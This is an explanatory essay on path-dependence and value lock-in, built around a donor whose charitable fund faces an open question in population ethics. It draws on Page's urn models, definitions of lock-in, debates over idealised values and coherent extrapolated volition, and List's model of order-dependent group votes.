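# Value lock-in and path-dependence: how social influence, order and institutions can settle which values last

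## What path-dependence and value lock-in mean

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Value lock-in is an event after which those with the power to shape the future will very probably keep to a much narrower range of values than was possible before. Economists and political scientists developed the idea of path-dependence to explain why societies end up with particular technologies, laws and institutions. Philosophers and AI researchers have more recently asked whether a society's values could become fixed in a similar way, and for how long. Both ideas apply to any agent that acts on values, whether a person, a group, an institution or an AI system. They matter most where the agent's values leave an important question open, because something else then has to settle it.

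### A donor with an open question

Suppose a wealthy woman endows a charitable fund to run for centuries. She wants the money to do as much good as possible, and she cares about strangers as much as about her neighbours. But she has no settled view on whether adding a happy life to the world is good in itself. This is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many.

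The fund's grants depend on whether extra happy lives are good. If they are, human extinction would prevent every happy life that might have followed, and averting it is a strong candidate for the whole budget. If they are not, extinction is still terrible for the people who die in it, but the loss is far smaller, and the fund may do more good by improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. The donor finds both positions appealing, and her other values don't favor either one.

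Her friends might break it. Suppose she moves to a city where the people she has dinner with every week work on preventing engineered pandemics. She hears their case often and comes to admire them, and after two years it would feel odd to fund anything else. In another city, among people who run rural clinics, she would have come to favor their work instead. Lukas Gloor remarks in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that views in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) cluster by place and by what people happened to read first. He gives no data for this observation.

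The order in which she reads could have the same effect. She has two books on her desk. One argues that adding happy people makes the world better, and the other that morality gives us reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. Whichever she reads first persuades her, and she starts adjusting her other opinions to fit it. By the time she opens the second book, she has a position to defend, so she reads it looking for the mistake.

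The lawyers need a clause stating the fund's purposes, so they adapt one from an earlier client's charter. It might read "to safeguard the future of humanity" or "to relieve poverty and disease", and the donor would sign either, since she favours both. The first director hires staff who believe in the clause, the staff build up expertise in the matching field, and forty years later the trustees would find it expensive and embarrassing to change course. Unlike the friends and the books, the charter can settle what the fund does without changing the donor's mind.

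### Path-dependence and the order of events

Scholars have used the term "path-dependence" both strictly and loosely. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, treated it as a property of contingent, irreversible processes. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, stressed timing and sequence, and how small or accidental events can have large consequences that are almost impossible to reverse. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the phrase had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and set out to distinguish the ways it can matter.

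Page mainly distinguishes processes in which the order of past events matters from those in which only the events themselves matter. Let hₜ be the history up to time t, as an ordered list. In a path-dependent process, the next outcome is a function of that list, xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(hₜ), so swapping two entries can change the result. In a "phat"-dependent process, which Page named with an anagram of "path", the next outcome is a function of the same entries regardless of order, xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ({hₜ}). His example is a jury whose members announce their opinions one at a time. The process is phat-dependent if each juror looks only at how many of the others have said "guilty" so far, and path-dependent if a juror also gives weight to who spoke first.

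The Polya process, a standard model, shows that chance can determine a long-run outcome even when the order of events is irrelevant. An urn holds one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing maroon next depends only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn so far, whatever their order. For example, three maroon draws followed by a brown one leave four maroon balls and two brown, as does a brown draw followed by three maroon. Each sequence has a probability of one in twenty, and after either one the chance that the next ball is maroon is two in three. Over many draws the share of maroon balls can settle at any level, and only the luck of the draws decides which.

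The distinction matters for the donor because different accidents could change her final view in each case. If her view depends only on which books she has read, she will reach the same one whichever book she opens first, provided she finishes both. A friend who lends her only one of them could still change the result. If the order matters too, she could reach a different view depending on which she reads first, even if she finishes both. This narrower phenomenon, in which the same considerations or decisions give a different result in a different order, is an order effect. Path-dependence, in the broad sense used in debates about values, covers both of Page's kinds.

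Page also distinguished history that affects what happens next from history that affects where things end up. For example, which parts of the American West gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years. The westward expansion itself may not have depended on that history, since people would probably have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike. Page tied this distinction to the Ergodic Theorem. Under the theorem, a process has the same long-run pattern wherever it began if it has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other.

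The theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to shape the distant future with a charter. Suppose the fund has two possible purposes, and each year there is a 1% chance that the trustees vote to switch to the other one. After 35 years, the chance that the fund is pursuing its original purpose is about 75%. After two centuries it is about 51%, so knowing the first charter barely helps us predict what the fund is doing. Writers on the long-term future call this washing out, which means that an action's effects fade until they no longer change the expected long-run outcome.

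Even so, if the yearly chance of a switch is one in ten thousand, the original purpose has a 98% chance of being in force after two centuries. As Page noted, a long-run equilibrium can be so far off that predicting it is pointless. The theorem also no longer applies if the rules change as the process runs, for example if every decade under one charter makes the trustees less willing to amend it. In the extreme case, which Page called the Founder Process, the first draw from the urn decides which colour stays and someone removes the other ball for good, so every later draw repeats the first. A charter that no trustee can or will amend works like that.

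### Under-defined values

The donor may simply not have worked out her view yet. There may be a fact about what she would conclude if she thought about population ethics for long enough. Philosophers use the term "idealised values" for the values a person would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed. On this reading, the donor's idealised values answer her question and are, in Gloor's phrase, "here for us to discover".

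The other possibility is that the donor has no single set of values to discover. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when even complete knowledge of their beliefs and psychology would not single out one set of values as theirs. A thought experiment can separate the two cases. The donor reflects under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and good advice, then repeats the exercise with small changes in how it is set up. If she reaches the same answer every time, she simply didn't know her values at the start. If she confidently reaches different answers in different runs, or is still undecided afterward, her values were under-defined. Whether real people would reach the same answer every time is disputed, and Gloor doubts that most would do so on every question.

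Gloor compares "doing good impartially" to athletic fitness. The ideal body for a marathon is different from the ideal body for a 100-metre sprint, so someone who wants to become as fit as possible can't work out which to train for by studying the word "fitness" further. He thinks the same problem arises when people apply "doing good impartially" to contested areas such as population ethics, where there are several defensible ways to make the idea precise.

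Under-definedness comes in degrees, and much of it is harmless. A donor can make all her grants without a view on some exotic thought experiment. Under-definedness matters when she faces a decision that her values don't settle. It also changes how we should describe the influence of the friends, the books and the lawyers. If the donor has idealised values that favour preventing extinction, then friends who steer her towards clinics have led her into a mistake, and more thought might correct it. But if her values are under-defined, they gave no right answer for her to miss. Her friends have settled what she values, and different friends would have settled it differently with equal justification.

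### Lock-in

An influence on one donor may fade when she dies. Lock-in concerns influences that do not fade, and defining it has turned out to be awkward. The most natural definition is that something is locked in when nobody can change it. EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a short reference entry, takes this line: the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has a similar definition. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, used the term more narrowly, for an artificial general intelligence that permanently fixes its own goals in place. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.)

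Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), dropped the idea of impossibility and defined lock-in through uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if two things hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, with far fewer possibilities that have more than a trivial probability.

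Global value lock-in is the same pattern applied to values. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The definition also includes lock-ins that eventually end, if they last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the long-run future is.

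The relevant uncertainty is that of an imagined, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats some things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, as random. If it were an actual person's uncertainty, we could lock in the future just by learning more about it. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this standard because it rules out nearly every future that was open before.

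Defining lock-in by how likely change is works better than the simpler definition, which asks whether change is possible. Suppose the fund's trustees had full legal power to rewrite the charter, but each generation picked successors for their devotion to it. They could change the purpose at any meeting, but they never would. Whether change is possible here is unclear, because it depends on what we count as an option for people who have no wish to take it. But the charter is clearly very unlikely to change. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), regards cases like this, where those in power could change course but won't, as among the central ones that "lock-in" should cover.

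Under the uncertainty definition, a locked-in future can still change a great deal. A society might cycle between boom and bust forever, so that its range of trajectories is locked in though its condition at any moment is not. MacAskill's other example is a world in which either the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country won could still make a lasting difference to how good the future is likely to be. The donor's fund could likewise replace its whole portfolio every ten years and still pay only for preventing extinction for as long as it exists.

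The definition has costs, and its authors admit one of them. It makes no distinction between a ruler who rashly fixes his first guess about the ideal society and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. "Notable" and "significantly" are also matters of judgement, so there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and milder forms of path-dependence. For that reason MacAskill prefers to work with a broader idea, persistent path-dependence, which has three conditions:

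- **Contingency.** The effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- **Persistence.** The effect will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, assuming that future is long.
- **Predictable value.** The effect should change what we expect the future to be worth, even very far ahead.

Many historical legacies fail at least one of these conditions. Petrol engines dominated the roads for a century, but Page suspects they would have won in almost any rerun of history, because people in a largely rural America could carry fuel in a can but had no similar way to carry electricity. If so, their dominance was persistent, at least on a human scale, but not contingent. Which side of the road a country drives on is contingent and might last indefinitely, but it gives us little reason to expect a better or worse future. The donor's charter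 is clearly contingent, since it came out of a lawyer's files. It could also have predictable value, if we have some idea which purpose does more good. Persistence is the hardest condition for it to meet, because a few centuries is a long time for a charity but very short compared with the millions of years that civilisation might last.

### Why longtermists care

Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. The standard objection, called washing out, is that nearly everything we do now will cease to matter over thousands or millions of years. Many longtermists have accepted this for everything except extinction, which is permanent. They have concluded that preventing extinction deserves priority over trying to improve the values or institutions of the civilisation that survives.

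Persistent path-dependence would undercut that conclusion. If events in the near future can fix which values guide civilisation for most of its existence, then influencing those events could matter as much as ensuring that civilisation survives. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, the spread between how well and how badly it might go) to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgement and rests largely on what he thinks AGI would make possible.

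He also argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who inhabits the future. To think it worthwhile on that basis, we need some view about whether human civilisation would be better than its replacements, and sceptics say we cannot make such long-range judgements about value.

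Lock-in is not bad by definition. A permanent dictatorship with cruel values would be a catastrophe, and much of the writing on lock-in is about avoiding something like it. But people who care about basic human rights might well want those rights to be secure for a very long time. MacAskill suggests that the American founders could turn out to be an example of this kind of lock-in. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted in recognisable form for more than 250 years. If the United States led in building superintelligent AI, and AGI-run institutions then enforced the same values, the founders would have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked.

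Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later. They see promise in institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The donor could try this on a small scale with a charter that requires the trustees to reopen the question of happy lives once a generation and makes that requirement very hard to delete. She would have to draft it carefully, because the methods that protect such a clause would protect a fixed purpose just as well.

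## Would careful reflection lead a person to one set of values?

The donor might hope that thinking harder would free her values from the influence of her friends, her books and her lawyers. Several theories of value also rely on reflection. They treat a person's idealised values, the ones she would hold after reflecting under ideal conditions, as the test of what is good for her or what she ought to value. Nobody can reflect under ideal conditions, so the debate relies on thought experiments. Much of it is about whether "ideal conditions" describes a single process that leads to a single result.

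### Advisers who have lived every life

Full-information accounts tie a person's good to what she would want if she knew everything relevant about the lives open to her. In the version that the philosopher Peter Railton published in the 1980s, a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual, ignorant self to pursue. A fully informed donor would have no use for a beginner's book on population ethics, but she might well want her actual self to read one.

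David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asked how the adviser could learn what all these lives are like. Descriptions seem insufficient, because someone who has never been a parent or a monk can't fully grasp either life from a report, so the adviser needs first-hand experience. The simplest arrangement is for her to live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. Suppose one is a quiet life in a village whose people know nothing of anywhere else. She could learn what that life is like by living it first, but not after being a film star and a general, because part of the villager's experience is having nothing to compare it with. She might instead find the village dull or a relief, depending on what came before. No single order lets her experience every life as the person leading it would.

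Sobel also considered wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. This stops one life from affecting the next, but the adviser must still compare them. She loved the monastery as a monk but would have hated it as a general. The reaction she trusts will depend on her character when the memories return.

Connie Rosati (1995) argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that people with different temperaments take in the same facts differently, so an adviser who could appreciate every life would need traits that the actual person lacks. The more we change the adviser to make her fully informed, the less obvious it is why the person should listen to her.

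Both arguments show that the order of experiences *could* change the adviser's verdict, but not how often it would. Presumably an adviser would reject a life of constant pain wherever it came in the sequence, so the worry is greatest when she chooses between lives that each seem good to the person living them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, brought the same idea into AI research in 2004, when he proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which argues for an alternative, calls this the long-standing proposal for defining the human values that AI systems should learn.

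Under the proposal, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the predicted wishes that agreed with one another.

This needs two kinds of convergence. Different ways of extrapolating one person should give roughly the same answer, and the answers for different people should overlap. Yudkowsky assumed only that there would be enough agreement to give the AI something worthwhile to do, not that either kind of convergence would be complete. He used "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes come out unpredictable or random, and he wanted the AI to hold back in those cases. If half of the donor's extrapolated selves valued extra happy lives and half did not, the AI would take no instruction from her on that question, but it could still act on her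 wish to relieve pain.

Someone still has to decide which extrapolations to run. If the AI always models the donor with the same friends and the same reading list, it will get the same answer each time, and the spread will look small. The condition that people should have "grown up further together" also makes the company people keep part of the procedure, without specifying whose company or in what circumstances.

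### Environments and strategies

Lukas Gloor divides a procedure for ideal reflection into an environment, meaning the tools and options a person has, and a strategy, meaning how she uses them.

His own favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows every school of philosophy and tries to stay neutral between values. The person can talk to simulated historical figures, simulate a life as someone of another sex, ethnicity or social class to check for bias, or have a copy of herself experience new emotions. The copies write up what they learn, and she may hand the final decision to one of them if an insight is too hard to put into words. At the end, someone must give the AI a precise statement of her values.

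This environment would let her test her own path-dependence directly. In Gloor's example, she could find out what she would value if she had first met effective altruists in San Francisco instead of Oxford, or if she had read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after *LessWrong*, a blog on rationality and AI, instead of before it.

Suppose our donor runs the test and her two copies reach opposite views on happy lives. She has learned that her view depends on her history, but not which history to trust. She could side with the copy she finds more convincing, but her own history affects what convinces her. She could average the two views. She could also run a thousand more copies and count their votes, but she would have to choose which histories to include.

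Gloor describes a range of strategies for handling this, from conservative to open-minded. At the conservative end, a person protects the opinions she already has against drift, which turns them into what he calls convictions. If she has made up her mind completely, she gets nothing further from reflection. At the open-minded end, she tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions. Most people fall somewhere between, and they may be firm about one question and open about another. He suspects that where a person falls depends on intellectual history and on psychological traits such as how much she dislikes leaving questions unresolved.

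A donor who follows an open-minded strategy must eventually commit to an answer, because the AI needs one. If there is a moral truth that she could recognise, she should commit when she recognises it. If there isn't, she has no clear point at which to commit. Gloor doubts that purely passive reflection would reliably finish.

### Choices that could steer the result

The clearest example is the choice between reflecting alone and reflecting with others. Centuries alone by the lake could leave the donor lonely and bored, which might distort her thinking. But if she brings people along, she may want to impress them, or come to share the values of those she loves. Gloor offers no neutral arrangement, and there may not be one.

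Removing urgency also changes the question she faces. In the real world, people are dying of malaria while she thinks, but the reflection environment puts the outside world on pause, so nobody needs rescuing. Gloor suggests that people there would be less likely to build an identity around solving an urgent problem and more likely to see themselves as guarding plans for a future utopia. The donor might therefore lean towards preventing extinction simply because the clinics no longer feel pressing. She could be seeing the matter more clearly, or the shift could be a side effect of the environment.

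Framing is also hard to remove. Even an adviser designed to be neutral has to choose its words and which argument to present first, and it needs some method of doing philosophy before it can give advice. The donor could reduce the adviser's influence by asking for a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, with each set of answers leading to a type of values, like a personality quiz. Gloor would not want to undergo that procedure, because the person answering wouldn't understand enough to control the outcome. He grants that its designers could make sure it never produced fanatics.

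For order effects, Gloor points to a model of deliberation built on reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles, her judgements about particular cases and the rest of her beliefs all fit together. In the model, her attachment to her principles grows each time she reaches equilibrium with everything she has considered so far. Some invented numbers show what follows:

1. The donor starts with no attachment to either view of happy lives. Each of her two books contains an argument of strength 3.
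2. She reads the first book, accepts its view and adjusts her other opinions until everything fits. Reaching equilibrium gives her an attachment of 4 to that view.
3. She reads the second book. Its argument has a strength of 3, which is less than 4, so she keeps the first view.

If she swaps the books, she ends up with the other view, although she has read the same arguments. But if the second argument had a strength of 6, it would win whichever book she read first. Order therefore decides the outcome only when attachment outweighs the difference in strength between the arguments. The donor could also protect herself by reading both books before trying to make her opinions fit, which is a point in favour of open-minded reflection. She couldn't do this with every argument, because she has to settle some questions about how to reason before she can assess anything.

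Gloor also lists ways reflection might go wrong. Someone who sets out to study pleasure could spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget why she started. An outsider could simulate her reflection environment to try to influence its result. Or she could encounter an argument that works by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. He imagines a sweet so delicious that people who tasted it would give up all their other values to get more, and would feel that they had discovered a morality centred on sweets.

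### Status and moral views

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, thinks competition already shapes how people reason about morality. In a comment that Gloor quotes, he says that people's deliberation is tied to gathering resources, including by displaying intelligence, loyalty and wealth.

Dai goes further in the comments on *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He argues that people use morality partly to cooperate, partly as a weapon against rivals and partly to compete for status. Ordinary people gain status by appearing virtuous, and philosophers by appearing sophisticated. On this account, the donor's dinner companions affect her values both by giving her arguments and by making some conclusions more rewarding to hold than others.

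If Dai is right, it is unclear what should happen to status in ideal reflection. Removing it might make the donor's thinking more honest and careful. But Gloor notes that competition may also be a safeguard, since it discourages people from adopting values they couldn't live by in ordinary circumstances. Without it, the donor's values might become more extreme.

Carlsmith replied to Dai that he pictures his own ideal adviser as a ghost outside society, with little need to signal anything. The ghost starts with Carlsmith's present desire for status, but he expects it to care less about his status once it has looked at the world as a whole. Dai still saw no reason to imagine his own idealised self this way unless some fact about morality required it.

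Dai described his account as a claim about what morality does for people, and he said he wasn't sure what it implied for theories of value. The account doesn't show that views with a social origin are mistaken. Its cooperative part could even favour some convergence, since people who have to live together need rules that most of them can accept. But the account gives less reason to expect that removing "social distortion" would reveal a person's real values, because competition may have helped to form most of their values.

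### The authority of an idealised self

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the general position "idealising subjectivism", the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, because she would have the right attitude towards it after some process of idealisation. He finds the view attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values without supposing that values exist independently of anyone. For example, someone who dotes on a robot puppy because he believes it is conscious would stop caring about its happiness if he knew it was not. Someone else might drop a cause on discovering that his passion for it came from a wish to impress a friend.

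The robot's owner already cares about conscious animals and has a fact wrong, so he has made an ordinary mistake about how to get what he wants. The second case involves no such mistake. We have to decide that a passion with that origin shouldn't count, and another idealisation might count it. Carlsmith thinks idealisation gets much of its appeal from cases like the robot, though most of what it has to settle is in cases like the friend.

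Carlsmith assumes that human minds contain a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, with no separate place where goals are stored. If people's goals were stored separately, as a simple AI's instruction to make paperclips might be, we could add knowledge and intelligence while holding the goals fixed. Instead, an idealisation procedure has to turn these desires, habits and intuitions into a coherent set of values, so we can't test the procedure by asking whether it kept the person's values the same.

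He considers three ways to choose the procedure, and finds trouble with each:

- **Pick one that is best for anybody**, such as giving the person full information. But if incomplete knowledge of the world can't tell her what to want for its own sake, complete knowledge won't either. The order in which she acquires it may also matter.
- **Use the procedure she actually favours.** She may be torn between procedures, just as she is torn between values. Yudkowsky's appeal to the person she wishes she were runs into this problem if she wishes to be several different people. Her favourite procedure could also be a bad one, for instance if it locked in her present beliefs before she had learned much.
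- **Use the procedure she would favour if idealised.** This is circular, like holding a vote on the best voting system without saying how to count the votes. It also rules out very little. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might sincerely describe the brainwashing as the moment she saw the light.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can't understand. It compares their appeal to abstract jazz, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree if he went through the process that produced this being. But he would also become an egoist if he read a certain novel, and he doesn't regard that as a reason to read it. He can know what a process would make him value without knowing whether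 to trust it.

Carlsmith concludes that an idealised self has only as much authority as the actual person gives it. A friend was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble the villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every reasonable procedure led to it. It may often be wise to listen to idealised selves as advisers, but at some point the person has to choose what to value instead of predicting what someone else would choose.

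If the donor isn't trying to meet any standard, it's unclear how her choice can be non-arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer. A reader of the essay added that everyone's choice of advisers is influenced by their own history. The donor's upbringing and friends have already influenced which imagined selves she trusts. Carlsmith's argument makes her responsible for the choice, but the choice is still path-dependent.

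### Reasons to expect convergence

Moral realists, who believe that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, can accept nearly all these stories and still expect people to agree in the end. Two students who learn mathematics from different textbooks may at first find different theorems obvious, but if both keep going and check their work, we expect them to accept the same proofs. Dai suggests that idealising subjectivism may be a temporary stand-in, used until we understand what morality is. When people understood mathematics less, a similar theory, that mathematical truth is whatever an ideal version of you would believe, might have served them well enough.

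The version of moral realism that Gloor takes most seriously predicts that philosophically sophisticated people would converge after ideal reflection. He thinks this is probably false, because he considers "doing good impartially" as open to interpretation as athletic fitness. But he concedes that moral views that look separate may be parts of a single, much larger one.

Moral progress gives the realist some support. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham argued for abolishing slavery, giving women equal rights and taking animal suffering seriously, well before most people agreed. A realist could say that he reached these views early because careful reasoning leads there. Gloor instead uses the example to suggest that modern moral thinking may not be so far ahead of the best thinking of the past. Bentham is also only one philosopher, chosen because later generations liked his conclusions,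 so his case is weak evidence of where most paths of reflection lead.

Realism also doesn't guarantee that the donor's own idealised selves would converge. Carlsmith distinguishes a form of realism on which idealised people always come to value what is truly valuable from one on which some never do. Convergence wouldn't prove that she had found the truth, either. He raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that every version of a person would adopt it on the way to full information, whatever precautions she took. Her idealised selves would then all agree even if the idea were wrong.

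Some order effects are surely errors that more reflection would correct. The donor who reads her second book only to look for mistakes could notice that she is being unfair to it. She could reread the books in reverse order, ask a copy of herself to defend the view she rejected, and lower her confidence in any opinion that depended on the sequence. An ideal reasoner would have centuries for such checks, far longer than the few minutes of reflection that experiments can test. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed proceeding in small steps, with each improved self deciding how to make the next improvement. He thought this would work well for obvious problems, such as having to reason under the threat of catastrophe, but would then leave the donor with hard questions about which idealisations are best.

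This reply is strongest when the donor already accepts a standard that the error violates, such as giving both sides a fair hearing. It is weaker if she would treat both books fairly whichever she read first, but would still reach different conclusions depending on the order. More reflection might produce an argument that breaks the tie, or new arguments that she again weighs differently depending on her history.

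Carlsmith considers at length the reply that the remaining variation may be too slight to worry about. Many useful concepts are vague, and people can be bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs would disqualify them. Almost none of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those pursuits mistakes for him even if the selves disagree about much else. He might also prefer a world that any of them would create to the one he would create without further thought.

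But idealised selves can agree on what to avoid and still disagree widely about what to do. The donor's could all reject cruelty and still spend her fund on entirely different things. Some people's idealised values may also be dangerous. Althaus argues in *David Althaus's Shortform* that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could survive long reflection. A fanatic might regard giving up his beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and so use powerful AI to make the world fit them. Reflection might lead such a person very reliably to one set of values, but those values could still endanger everyone else.

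The disagreement is partly empirical, and nobody has the data to settle it. Carlsmith guesses that one person's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where the reflection started. The arguments for convergence seem stronger on questions where a person's commitments already support one answer than on questions like the donor's, where thoughtful people's basic intuitions conflict.

### Forming convictions or waiting

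The donor can't carry out ideal reflection, but she can decide how much weight to give its unknown result. Gloor calls this deferring to moral reflection, which in practice means treating her present views as provisional and acting on what she might later come to value. Thinking more now is worthwhile when the gain in clarity outweighs the disadvantage of acting on less settled values in the meantime.

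He gives two reasons why she needn't always defer. First, designing a reflection procedure requires judgements about company, framing and much else. If she is competent to make those judgements now, it's unclear why she couldn't also judge some moral questions. Second, she is more familiar with questions about helping people than with designing experiments on simulated copies of herself, so her moral intuitions may be more reliable than her intuitions about the experiments.

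A reader of Gloor's post objected that this seemed unsafe. People remain deeply confused about matters such as consciousness, future technology may help them find far better arguments, and the only sure way to keep a view would be to refuse to hear objections. Gloor answered that a conviction is only an opinion that someone is very confident she won't change, and that occasionally she will change it. He agreed that most people should defer judgment on consciousness, since few urgently need to settle it. But he argued that someone choosing between a life of altruism and one of self-interest has to decide soon, and can already find most of the relevant information.

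Gloor thinks people can also be ready to form convictions about population ethics. When the group of people is fixed, the donor can try to give them what they want. This guidance fails when she is deciding who will exist, because both the number of new people and what they will be like are still open. Some possible people would be very grateful to have been created, while others would be happy but wouldn't have minded never existing. Gloor doubts that any new argument will bring all careful reasoners to one answer, and observes that people's positions often rest on a strong reaction to a fairly simple thought experiment.

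Some people would still defer as a bet on moral realism. They reason that if there is a moral truth, keeping an open mind gives them the best chance of finding it, and if there isn't, their choice of values matters much less. Gloor distinguishes two versions of this bet. He rejects the first, which concerns moral truths that can't be explained in terms of ordinary facts, as begging the question. The second concerns the kind of realism that predicts convergence.

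His answer to the second version depends on what the donor can already see. He pictures complete moral views as mountains. If she sees only fog, she should explore. If she sees several mountains and choosing one feels arbitrary, she should probably keep exploring, since she gives up nothing by looking for a single mountain she missed. But if she sees several and has already found one she wants to build her life around, going back to open-minded reflection puts that commitment at risk.

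The wager assumes that this loss would be small if realism were false. Gloor thinks it would be just as bad as missing the moral truth, because in both cases the donor's conviction consists of caring about helping people in a particular way, for reasons she can describe without the word "moral". Realism adds only that everyone else would come to care in the same way after ideal reflection. Someone who thinks a moral truth would have an authority beyond anything she cares about won't accept this comparison. Anyone who accepts it should let the weight she gives the wager depend on how likely she thinks realism is.

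Gloor doesn't recommend one policy for everyone. He thinks the donor can reasonably commit early if she finds one view compelling and could explain the rival view well enough to pass for one of its supporters, or if she distrusts her ability to resist unwanted drift in her values. Believing that a rational person must have an answer to everything is a poor reason to commit, and so is believing that she can't be mistaken about her own values if there is no moral truth. Waiting makes sense if she has tried to form a view and is still unsure. It makes less sense if she is waiting for the feeling of arbitrariness to go away, since that feeling may persist until she gets into the habit of forming views. She may also accept that her values will never settle the question and divide the fund between preventing extinction and running clinics, provided she understands that she might never learn which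 deserved the money, even with further reflection.

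## Models in which the order of decisions fixes the outcome

Order makes no difference to an agent with a complete and consistent ranking of its options, as long as every option stays available. Suppose the donor ranks ten charities from best to worst but hears about them one at a time, always keeping the better of the newcomer and her current favourite. When she hears about the best one she switches to it, and nothing she hears afterwards tempts her away. She ends up with the same charity whatever the order. (If two charities tie for first place, the order may decide which one she picks, but she considers them equally good.)

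For the order of decisions not to affect the outcome, the ranking of options must cover every pair and have no cycles, and early choices must leave later ones open. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built models in which one of these conditions fails. The people in these models never change their underlying views. Nobody persuades them or gives them a position to defend, so any effect of order comes from the way they make decisions.

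### Linked questions with binding answers

Suppose the donor leaves three trustees, Ada, Ben and Cleo, to decide whether adding happy lives is good. They split the question into three propositions and will vote on each: p, that the welfare of possible people counts; q, that adding happy lives is good; and "if p, then q".

| | p | If p, then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
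| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent. Ben thinks possible people count, but only as a reason not to create miserable lives. Cleo thinks they don't count, though she agrees that adding happy lives would be good if they did. Yet the majority accepts that possible people count and that, if they do, adding happy lives is good, while rejecting the conclusion that adding happy lives is good. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when a panel of judges votes on each part of a legal test.

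In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), the philosopher Christian List analysed a model in which a group takes linked questions one at a time and earlier decisions bind later ones. If the statements the group has already accepted imply an answer to the next question, it adopts that answer whatever the members think. Otherwise it goes by the majority.

If the trustees settle p and the link first, they have to accept q, although two of the three reject it. If they settle p and q first, they have to reject the link, and if they settle q and the link first, they have to reject p. In each case, the last decision goes against the majority. Of the six possible orders, two commit the fund to the view that adding happy lives is good, and four commit it to the opposite.

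Each order also leaves the fund with the complete views of one trustee: Ada's if q comes last, Ben's if the link comes last, and Cleo's if p comes last. A chair who sets the agenda can therefore choose whose views the fund adopts without changing anyone's mind.

The order of votes can even lead to a result that every voter opposes. In an example from List's 2002 working paper, three ministers all oppose a tax rise, but a different pair of them supports each of three spending increases, on education, health and defence. They agree that the government can't afford all three increases without raising taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the tax rise and later have to refuse the third increase. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved all three increases, so they must raise taxes.

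A fixed agenda can also reward insincere voting. Suppose q comes last and Ben cares most about rejecting it. If he votes honestly for p, the fund ends up accepting q. If he pretends to reject p, the earlier answers no longer imply anything about q, and the majority can reject it. List proved that no single member can gain by voting insincerely when the order makes no difference to the outcome, provided that extra votes for a statement never count against it.

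One person can face the same problem as the trustees. List uses "initial dispositions" to mean the answers a person would give if they considered each question by itself. In his example, a man finds it plausible that school-leavers should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. He also finds it plausible that national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify it. Depending on where he starts, he can reach either conclusion by steps that are all logically valid. If he starts with freedom, he rejects national service and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he accepts national service and later has to deny that school-leavers should be free.

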